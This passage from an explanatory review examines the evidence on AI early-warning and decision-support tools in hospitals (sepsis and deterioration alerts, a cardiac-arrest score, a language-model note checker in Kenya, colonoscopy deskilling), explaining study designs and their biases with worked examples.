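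The 20% fall in mortality in Cheney's title covers the two years to June 2024. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the index went live across the system in March 2024, after pilots at one hospital from May 2023 and three more later that year. Much of the fall therefore probably happened before most hospitals had the tool. Adjusting for how ill patients are does not remove a trend caused by better care.

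The definition of high risk could also have shifted. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the team adjusted the alert because it was too sensitive before setting its risk bands, and that the group was still introducing Epic's record system in 2024. Even with a fixed threshold, the score depends on what staff record. If nurses check vital signs more often once they know about the alerts, more patients will briefly score above 60, including some who were never in much danger.

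Suppose that 1,000 patients score above 60 before the change and 231 of them (23.1%) die. After the change, the same 1,000 patients score above 60, along with 300 others, of whom 12 (4%) die. The death rate among high-risk patients falls to 18.7% (243 of 1,300), although no lives have been saved. Risk adjustment would correct some of this fall, but only if it captured how the extra patients differed.

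The health system said that the death rate among all inpatients had fallen by 15% six months into the full rollout, and a change in definition cannot lower that rate. Relabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although the 15% figure had not been peer reviewed and overall mortality was already falling. A better check would be to apply one version of the score to the stored data from both periods and compare the share of inpatients who scored above 60.

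### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the change to estimate the existing trend, then tests whether outcomes departed from it. A common model is:

Log odds of death = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, b is the existing trend, c is the sudden jump, and d is any change in the trend. Suppose yearly death rates are 6.0%, 5.8% and 5.6% before an alert is introduced and 5.4%, 5.2% and 5.0% after it. A before-and-after comparison shows a fall in the average rate from 5.8% to 5.2%, but a time series analysis shows almost no effect, because the rate was already falling by 0.2 percentage points a year.

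This design can still mislead if something else changes when the tool is introduced, such as how staff record diagnoses. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, found such a case in four NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. They tracked deaths within 30 days of admission among patients with serious bacterial infections between 2010 and 2020. The trusts' sepsis tools were simple rules based on vital signs and blood tests.

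| Trust | What changed | Odds of death after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper sepsis tool, April 2016 | No clear change |
| B | Digital sepsis alert, May 2016 | No clear change |
| C | Digital sepsis alert, April 2017 | 14% lower (5% to 21%) |
| D | Electronic records but no sepsis tool, March 2019 | 27% higher (0.6% to 60%) |

Unadjusted mortality was significantly lower in trusts A, B and C after they introduced their tools. Deaths were already falling at trust B before it introduced its alert, whereas at trust C they had been rising and began to fall afterwards.

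The researchers think the apparent rise in deaths at trust D came from changes in coding and recording. If so, a change in record-keeping can produce a larger effect than the one at trust C. Trust C also introduced its alert in the same month that new national guidelines on coding sepsis came in.

Recorded sepsis tends to increase when a hospital starts screening for it, which adds milder cases and lowers the death rate. For this reason, Honeyford and colleagues selected patients by a broad list of infections instead of by a sepsis diagnosis. They also checked patients who had upper gut bleeding but none of these infections, and found no significant fall in deaths. That makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation for the result at trust C, but it does not rule out a coding change that affected only infections.

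In trusts A and B, the tools seemed to reduce deaths among older patients but not younger ones. Trust A's tool was on paper, so this pattern does not depend on the alert being digital.

### Staggered rollouts

When hospitals adopt a tool on different dates, researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting. This resembles a stepped-wedge trial, except that managers usually choose the order. If they start with the hospitals that are most ready to improve, the tool will look better than it is.

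*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports on a programme that Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, introduced at 19 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. Only the first three hospitals started in random order. Every hour, software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. It raised an alert when the risk reached 8%. At this threshold, it detected about half of these events and produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

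Ward staff did not see the score. Specially trained nurses working remotely read the flagged patient's chart, then contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the physician, who could start a rescue plan, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurses kept following the patient and checked that the hospital met the programme's standards.

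Where the programme was running, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of an alert, compared with 20.4% of patients who reached the same score where it was not running. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar estimates the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 26 alerts.

This evidence is stronger than New Jersey's in two ways. The researchers recalculated the scores in every period from stored data, so the definition of high risk stayed the same. They also counted deaths after discharge. The New Jersey figures cover only deaths in hospital, so they would improve if more dying patients went home or to a hospice.

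Among patients without an alert, deaths hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which is evidence against a general improvement in care. But their admissions to intensive care fell by 6%, so something changed for them too. Escobar found no consistent differences in treatment that could explain the fall in deaths, and does not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied a much simpler arrangement at three South Korean hospitals that could not afford a rapid response team. The hospitals added DeepCARS, the cardiac arrest score that a larger trial is now testing. Staff were trained in what the scores meant and saw them beside the patient's vital signs, with an alert at 90, but had no protocol for how to respond.

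The study covered 164,761 admissions from 2022 to mid-2025. Cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent with the tool (adjusted rate ratio 0.79, 0.65 to 0.96), and deaths in hospital were 15% less frequent (0.85, 0.79 to 0.90).

The fall in deaths is surprisingly large. There were 983 deaths with the tool in use, so a 15% reduction implies that about 173 more patients would have died without it. Only 1,240 admissions had an alert. If the alerts prevented all 173 deaths, they saved one in seven of these patients, almost four times the rate at Kaiser Permanente, and did so without a response team. Staff could also see scores below 90 and may have acted on them, but at least part of the fall seems likely to have another cause.

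Changes over time are the obvious alternative explanation for the better outcomes with the tool. The hospitals adopted it at such similar times that patients with and without it overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, so the researchers left calendar year out of their main model. A nationwide disruption of health care in 2024 covered nearly the whole period with the tool at one hospital, which supplied 44% of the admissions in the tool group. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still 29% lower with the tool, but the reduction in cardiac arrests was no longer statistically significant.

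Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, which sells DeepCARS. These ties matter more in this kind of study than in a trial with a fixed plan, because the result depends on choices such as how to handle calendar time. The paper explains that choice and describes its findings as supportive, not confirmatory.

### Patients on either side of the threshold

Regression discontinuity compares patients just below an alert threshold with patients just above it, rather than patients from different periods. If the threshold is 65, a patient whose score peaks at 65.1 triggers an alert and one whose score peaks at 64.9 does not, but the two are probably much alike. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to the outcomes of those above it. The gap between the lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of the alert.

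The main risk of bias is that patients scoring just above and just below 65 may differ in ways other than the alert. For instance, if nurses delayed entering a bad reading to avoid an alert, some of the sickest patients would score just below 65, and the alert would look more effective than it was.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician received an alert prompting them to meet briefly and work through a checklist of possible causes. They did not have to take any particular action afterwards.

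The main analysis used the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, giving more weight to those closest to it. The outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

Several checks supported the design. Scores did not cluster unusually on either side of 65, and patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at that score. When the researchers repeated the analysis on patients whose scores staff had not seen, they found no significant gap (an increase of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1).

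The estimate is still fragile. When the analysis included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the confidence interval included zero. None of the separate outcomes changed significantly. The estimate for deaths was a reduction of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the fall in deaths in New Jersey.

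Fewer escalations may not mean that fewer patients deteriorated. When Gallo and colleagues added deaths to the outcome, the reduction shrank to 7.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. The change may be due to chance, or some meetings may have ended in a decision not to escalate care for a dying patient. The Stanford study also counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey alert was meant to increase such calls.

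The result applies only near the threshold because similar patients with and without alerts exist only there. Every eligible patient whose score reached 80 triggered an alert, so there was no comparable group without one. Staff may already have recognised that such a patient was deteriorating, in which case the alert would add little. Patients with a score of 40 may deteriorate so rarely that an alert could prevent almost nothing.

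Only 8% of the patients ever reached Stanford's threshold of 65, and fewer than half of those were within 7 points of it. The study therefore cannot show whether Stanford should lower its threshold to the 60 used in New Jersey. Gallo and colleagues suggest that a hospital could find out by changing the threshold and repeating the analysis at each new level.

### The score and the staffing around it

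| Programme | Response to an alert | Estimated effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Rapid response team notified by phone | One fewer per 30 high-risk patients |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse, then response nurse and physician | One fewer per 26 alerts |
| Stanford | Nurse and physician meet | No clear change near the threshold |
| English trusts | Varied | Lower in one of two trusts with digital alerts |
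| South Korea | No set response | One fewer per 7 alerts, if alerts explain the whole fall |

The South Korean hospitals had the largest benefit per alert, but they should have had the smallest if an organised response makes alerts more effective. This is more a reason to doubt the size of the South Korean estimate than to think that response teams are unnecessary. Other evidence suggests that a score can easily fail without an organised response. Escobar cites a study of an automated version of the NEWS score that nurses largely ignored and that changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions.

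Interviews with staff at three English hospital trusts are consistent with this. In Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, staff found alerts more useful on general wards, where an emergency outreach team was available day and night, and when they did not have to attend to several alert systems at once. These accounts help to explain how people use alerts, but three trusts are too few to show that the outreach teams reduced deaths.

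None of the designs fully separates the effect of the score from the effect of the response. At Kaiser Permanente, hospitals with the programme had response nurses on duty around the clock who had no regular patients. Experienced nurses with time to visit sick patients might save lives with a much simpler score, or with none. A small hospital would also find this staffing hard to copy, since Kaiser Permanente spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals.

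The Stanford study comes closest to isolating the alert's effect, because patients on both sides of the threshold were treated on the same units by the same trained staff. But its estimate still combines the effects of the alert and the meeting. It also leaves out any benefit to patients scoring below 65 from what staff learned in those meetings.

A staggered rollout could separate the effect of staffing from that of the new score if each hospital hired its response nurses first, had them use the existing warning score for some months, and only then switched to the new one. The change in deaths after the hiring would reflect the staffing, and the change after the switch would reflect the new score.

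## Records of what clinicians do with alerts

Most studies of patient outcomes show little of what happens between an alert and the outcome. Hospital software records much of this, including when an alert appeared, whether anyone opened it, which button they pressed, and what they ordered afterwards. These logs cover real patients during ordinary work, so they are good evidence of how often clinicians respond, but much weaker evidence of whether the response was right.

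### What a click means

An alert log can make a doctor appear to have relied too little on an alert when the doctor was already treating the patient or about to examine them. Suppose a sepsis alert appears at 2 pm, and a doctor opens it at 2:20 and dismisses it a minute later. The log records a rejected alert, which looks like under-reliance if the patient turns out to have sepsis. But the doctor may have ordered antibiotics at 1:30 and no longer needed the alert, or may have dismissed it to clear the screen and then gone to examine the patient.

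An acceptance is just as ambiguous, because the doctor may have made the same diagnosis before the alert appeared, or may have pressed "acknowledge" because they could not continue otherwise. An alert recorded as "shown" was on a screen, but it's possible that nobody read it.

To judge a clinician's response to an alert, researchers need to know whether the alert was correct and what the clinician had already done. They can account for earlier treatment fairly easily by excluding patients who were already receiving it. Determining whether the alert was correct is harder, because the clinician's response can change the outcome researchers use to judge the alert.

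### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The most detailed logs come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. It places an icon in the patient list instead of opening a pop-up. A clinician who clicks the icon sees the reasons for the alert and can record whether the patient has sepsis.

Johns Hopkins researchers analysed 469,419 encounters at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, including 8,033 of the 9,805 with sepsis (82%). Clinicians recorded a judgement for 89% of the flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they judged.

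The published figures allow a rough comparison of those judgements with the definition of sepsis that the researchers later applied to the records.

| Clinician's judgement | Sepsis in the records | No sepsis in the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | About 2,200 | About 15,400 | 17,599 |

The table shows about 2,200 apparent cases of under-reliance and 5,256 of over-reliance, but both numbers are probably too high. Clinicians recorded in TREWS whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so they could correctly answer no about a patient who developed it the next day. The definition of sepsis also required organ dysfunction, which prompt treatment may have prevented in some patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed.

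To count wrong dismissals more strictly, the researchers looked only at sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert and then received antibiotics for at least four days, or until death or transfer. When clinicians judged these patients' alerts within three hours, they confirmed 1,751 and dismissed 712, or 29%. The patients clearly needed treatment, though some of the dismissals may have been reasonable at the time.

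Clinicians were more likely to dismiss these alerts during evening and night shifts, and when the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. The dismissals for patients without typical symptoms are worrying, because an alert can add most when symptoms are not obvious. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used TREWS dismissed fewer alerts, and both groups were about 22% more likely to record a judgement within three hours. Experience with the tool may have made clinicians more responsive, or clinicians who respond to alerts may have been more likely to gain that experience.

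The outcome study covered 590,736 patients monitored at the same five hospitals and focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how their illness presented, and described the result as an association.

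That caution is necessary because, in the earlier log analysis, clinicians dismissed more alerts at night and in patients with complicated illness, so the patients without prompt confirmation were probably harder to treat. Freethink adds that an unanswered alert may be a sign that the team is small or overwhelmed, which could harm a patient with or without TREWS.

In the log analysis, sepsis patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed also had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours sooner than the others. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because doctors usually order antibiotics when they have just recorded that a patient has sepsis, but not when they have recorded that the patient doesn't.

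The university and two of the TREWS researchers are entitled to a share of revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology. The FDA (2026) cleared the company's sepsis flagging device on 30 April because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Equivalence does not show that the device reduces deaths. The ImmunoScore makes a single prediction after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture, whereas the new device monitors adult patients throughout their stay. Clinicians must not use its flag as the sole basis for diagnosing sepsis.

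Bayesian Health (2026) calls its device the first cleared product to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. But the device's 115 inputs include medications and consultation orders, which can reflect a doctor's suspicion, so the claim depends on how well the device performs before the first such order. In September, Bayesian Health announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device.

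HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the tool, TREWS, has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. That figure is close to the 18.7% reduction in the five-hospital study, which compared patients according to how clinicians responded to alerts. Because the study did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS, it cannot show how many deaths a hospital would prevent by installing the tool.

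### The Korean cardiac-arrest alert

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, made the same kind of comparison for DeepCARS, the score also used in the larger Korean studies. Of 35,627 admissions to one university hospital's general wards in 2023, 2,906 reached the alert threshold of 95. Staff did not have to act on an alert. The researchers compared the 1,409 patients (48.4%) whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest, whom they labelled the "usual care" group.

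| | Response within 24 hours | No response within 24 hours | Adjusted risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,409 | 1,497 | |
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) | 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88) |
| Deaths in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) | 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) |

The paper describes a non-randomised trial in which clinicians' behaviour determined each patient's group, so these differences may not be entirely due to the response. If they were, answering an alert would nearly halve the risk of cardiac arrest.

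Staffing is one likely source of bias. The rapid response team worked from 7 am to 6 pm on weekdays, which is 55 of the week's 168 hours. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many patients in the usual care group were admitted outside those hours.

An example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 alerts appear by day and 1,000 at night, and that responding to an alert does not change the patient's outcome. Staff respond to 80% of the daytime alerts and 30% of the night alerts. Of the patients, 1% of those with daytime alerts and 2% of those with night alerts have a cardiac arrest.

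| | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8 arrests in 800 patients (1%) | 2 in 200 (1%) |
| Night | 6 in 300 (2%) | 14 in 700 (2%) |
| Total | 14 in 1,100 (1.3%) | 16 in 900 (1.8%) |

Patients whose alerts received a response seem to have a 28% lower risk, although the response had no effect. Researchers can correct for this if they know when each alert appeared, because they can compare alerts from the same time of day. Park and colleagues adjusted for the weekday of admission, but a patient admitted on a Tuesday can trigger an alert at 3 am on Saturday. They also adjusted for age, sex, department, season and the NEWS score at admission. They had planned to collect data on patients' other illnesses but were unable to.

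Differences between the groups could bias the comparison in either direction. Patients whose alerts were answered had slightly worse NEWS scores at the time of the alert (4.11 compared with 3.76), which would make the response look less effective than it was. But patients whose alerts went unanswered had been sicker at admission and were about two years older, which would have the opposite effect.

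Adjusting for patients' characteristics cannot fix a second problem, immortal time bias. A patient counts as answered only if staff respond before any cardiac arrest. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 20 have an arrest, eight of them within 12 hours. After 12 hours, staff respond to a random half of the other 992 patients, again with no effect. The answered group has six arrests in 496 patients (1.2%), and the unanswered group, which includes the eight early arrests, has 14 in 504 (2.8%). The useless response appears to cut arrests by more than half, even though staff chose patients at random.

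How much this problem matters in the Korean trial depends on how many of the 31 arrests came soon after the alert. The survival curves do not remove it, because Park and colleagues measured time from the response for patients whose alerts were answered but from the alert for the others. Any arrest before a response could therefore appear only in the unanswered group. One remedy is to choose a time, such as four hours after the alert, group patients by whether their alert had been answered by then, and count only later arrests in both groups.

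Park and colleagues also report an E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. For cardiac arrest it was 3.11, so the factor would have to be about three times as common among patients whose alerts went unanswered and triple the risk of arrest, or have a similar combination of strengths. But a factor with a strength of only 1.54 on both counts could make the result statistically compatible with no effect, and thin staffing at night could plausibly be that strong. The E-value does not account for immortal time bias.

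Outcomes were worse when staff responded later. Patients whom staff reached after 20 to 24 hours had ten times the rate of arrest or death of those reached within four hours. Immortal time bias would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so this result gives some support for a real effect. But only 15 arrests and 24 deaths occurred among patients whose alerts were answered, and staff may have responded late because the patient had visibly got worse.

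Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, and they registered the trial only after it had ended. A real benefit is plausible, but the randomised trial of DeepCARS should give a better estimate, because it does not sort patients by how staff responded.

### Response rates and alert fatigue

Published response rates for AI alerts range widely, partly because researchers count different things.

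| Alert | What counted as a response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five US hospitals | A clinician recorded a judgement | 89% |
| DeepCARS, one Korean hospital | Reassessment or treatment within 24 hours | 48% |
| Epic sepsis model, one health system | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* takes the last figure from another publication. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins answered 89% of the TREWS alerts but confirmed only about a third of all alerts, so the TREWS and Epic figures do not mean that they followed seven times as much advice. The override rate for TREWS would be 11% if it counted only unanswered alerts and 66% if it also counted dismissals.

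*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* largely attributes TREWS's better results to the involvement of nurses and doctors in its design. That may have helped, but accuracy is another obvious possible explanation. About one in four patients flagged by TREWS had sepsis, while the Epic models have often produced many more false alerts for each true one.

Alert fatigue means that people respond less as alerts accumulate. A low response rate alone does not prove fatigue, since a nurse who ignores alerts that are nearly always false may be using her time well. To detect fatigue, researchers need to compare how people respond to equally important alerts on days with many alerts and on days with few.

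Among 3,775 patients in the TREWS logs who had sepsis and no antibiotic order before the alert, clinicians were less likely to record a judgement within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. The number of new admissions made no significant difference. This suggests that frequent alerts themselves contributed to late or missing judgements, although admissions are only a rough measure of how busy a unit is.

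Much of the older research on alert fatigue concerns warnings about drug interactions. A doctor sees such a warning while prescribing and may already know about the interaction and have accepted the risk. An AI score is usually an estimate of the patient's condition that someone has to check at the bedside. Override rates for drug warnings are therefore a poor guide to how often clinicians will ignore a sepsis score.

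### A language-model check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Penda's tool AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the notes during each visit.

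In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but in many cases clinicians had not followed advice that was correct and practical. This is clearer evidence of under-reliance than a dismissal rate, because the reviewers judged the advice itself.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. When a clinician finishes a section of the notes, the model returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the diagnosis or treatment unchanged. Acknowledgements therefore cannot be used to tell whether clinicians acted on red alerts.

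Testing exposed two problems that could cause alert fatigue. Early versions raised a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing, so clinicians had to write far more detailed notes than usual to avoid one. Acknowledging a red alert could also trigger a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which produced another alert. Penda relaxed the rule on missing history and fixed the repeated alerts.

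The study compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians used the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in 55% and 48%. The model may have missed the errors that remained, or clinicians may have seen a warning and carried on. The overall error rates don't show how often each happened.

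The share of visits in the AI group whose first output was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The first output was based on what clinicians wrote before they saw a warning, so the fall does not show that they ignored fewer warnings. Korom and colleagues interpret it as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that led to red alerts. Some may have learned mainly to complete their notes, since missing vital signs were enough to trigger a red alert. Better notes could also have improved the physicians' ratings, and the largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in history-taking.

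After an initial period, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, and the benefit grew. Penda had also continued to improve the software during that period, so the encouragement may not explain all of the increase. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

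Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' ratings showed a 13% reduction. The physicians' estimate is safer to rely on because two models from the same company may apply similar standards for good notes.

### Clinicians' reasons

Interviews and user testing can reveal different reasons for responses that look identical in a log. One reason clinicians at Penda ignored advice was its timing. An early design checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward, so Penda moved the checks earlier.

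Clinicians' previous experience with alerts may also affect how they respond to a new tool. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* draws on interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. The hospital's previous sepsis alert was a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria. Staff who have spent years closing pop-ups may dismiss a new tool's alerts out of habit, or they may welcome a tool that interrupts them less.

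Clinicians also described reasons for accepting AI output. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) reports the views of 18 cancer-care professionals and one developer of medical AI. They generally welcomed the tools, which they associated with less work and more reliable diagnosis, and acceptance grew once a tool fitted into the daily routine. Participants did not see a lack of explanations as a serious obstacle for image-based diagnosis, but some described over-reliance on the AI and less critical review of its results.

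Saving time may explain both the acceptance and the reduced checking, because a radiologist who checks every AI result as thoroughly as before saves little time. Khumalo and Alaqra recruited people who were familiar with AI, all but a few of whom used it. Their interviews show that people who work with these tools worry about over-reliance, but not how common over-reliance is.

### Why wards and experiments give different pictures

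Alert logs mostly seem to show under-reliance, while the experiments with planted errors mostly show over-reliance. One reason is that most sepsis alerts are false, so clinicians learn to doubt them, whereas the experiments usually present a diagnosis from a system that appears accurate. Participants in the experiments also have little else to do, so they have to consider the diagnosis. Hospital clinicians do not always become more sceptical, though. The radiologists who used the lung-clot tool rejected fewer of its findings over time.

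Logs also do not show over-reliance. TREWS failed to flag 1,772 patients with sepsis. If a doctor felt reassured because there was no icon beside a patient's name, the log has no record of it, because there was no alert to dismiss or accept. By contrast, in the mammography experiment that used real AI misses, researchers could measure how much less often readers found those cancers.

When a clinician accepts a false alert, the log entry looks like good cooperation. If the clinician then orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the false alert may count as a true one. The TREWS researchers acknowledged that they had no measure of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing caused by the alerts.

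A hospital could have experts review random samples of accepted alerts, dismissed alerts and patients without an alert to look for both kinds of error. The reviewers would need to see only what clinicians knew at the time, without the score or the later treatment. Even then, they could not tell whether a doctor who missed sepsis in an unflagged patient had relied on the absence of an alert or would have missed it anyway. To find that out, the hospital would have to compare such patients with similar ones on wards where the tool ran but clinicians could not see its alerts.

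## Studies of clinicians' skills after long use of AI

Clinicians need much the same skill to catch a tool's error as to do the task without the tool. Hospitals that rely on clinicians to check AI output therefore need to know whether long use of AI weakens that skill, a loss researchers call deskilling. Unlike over-reliance, which affects decisions made while viewing the tool's output, deskilling would also affect patients the clinician sees without the tool.

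### What a loss of skill would cost

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the AI was right about 87, and the doctor could have corrected seven of its 13 errors. Suppose that after some years with the tool, the doctor could correct only three. Together they could then get at most 90 patients right, down from 94. The hospital might not notice, because the AI would still be right about 87 patients. The loss would become obvious only if the tool broke down or started to fail on a new kind of patient.

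*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when a language model explained a wrong diagnosis persuasively, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Expertise does not always protect against wrong advice, however, since physicians in several of the planted-error experiments did much worse when they received it.

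### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software analyzes the video and marks suspected growths on the screen.

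Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

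| Centre | Detection rate before AI arrived | Detection rate without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The overall fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial fall.

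Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. If so, the doctors may have kept their ability to find adenomas but searched less carefully. That seems more plausible than experts with an average of 28 years' experience losing their ability within three months, although patients would be equally at risk either way.

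### Other explanations for the fall

Between the two periods, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio for finding an adenoma, from 0.70 to 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). But the model used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

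That missing information matters because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had seen first.

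The detection rate with AI gives some support to the explanation that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would tend to lower detection rates both with and without the software. The rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI in the first. Loss of skill could also explain both rates, but only if the software made up for about half of what the doctors had lost.

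Doctors may also have worked faster. It is unclear how much their total workload grew, because the extra diagnostic procedures partly replaced screening. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to show whether they sped up.

Because the trial randomly assigned the days without AI, it is less likely that easier patients were selected for those days. Random assignment makes the comparison between days with and without AI fairly trustworthy, but it does not make the comparison with the months before AI was introduced more reliable.

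Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, since the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This could explain why detection fell so much more at centre 3 than at centre 2, but not why the average of all four fell, unless the researchers had chosen centres that happened to be doing unusually well. The result depends heavily on centre 3. In the other three centres together, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which was not statistically significant. The fall was also concentrated among the five female endoscopists, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male endoscopists went from 25.2% to 22.4%.

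If the fall was real, it would also affect how to read randomised trials. When the same doctors work with and without AI, a trial can overstate AI's benefit because the doctors have become worse at working without it. This concern applies to MASAI, because the same radiologists read the mammograms of both groups.

### Norwegian endoscopists after AI was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

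| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. The inexperienced doctors had almost no lasting gain after allowing for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03). In the unadjusted rates they appear to have kept more than half of their gain, mostly because three of them, all with below-average rates, did few procedures in the last phase.

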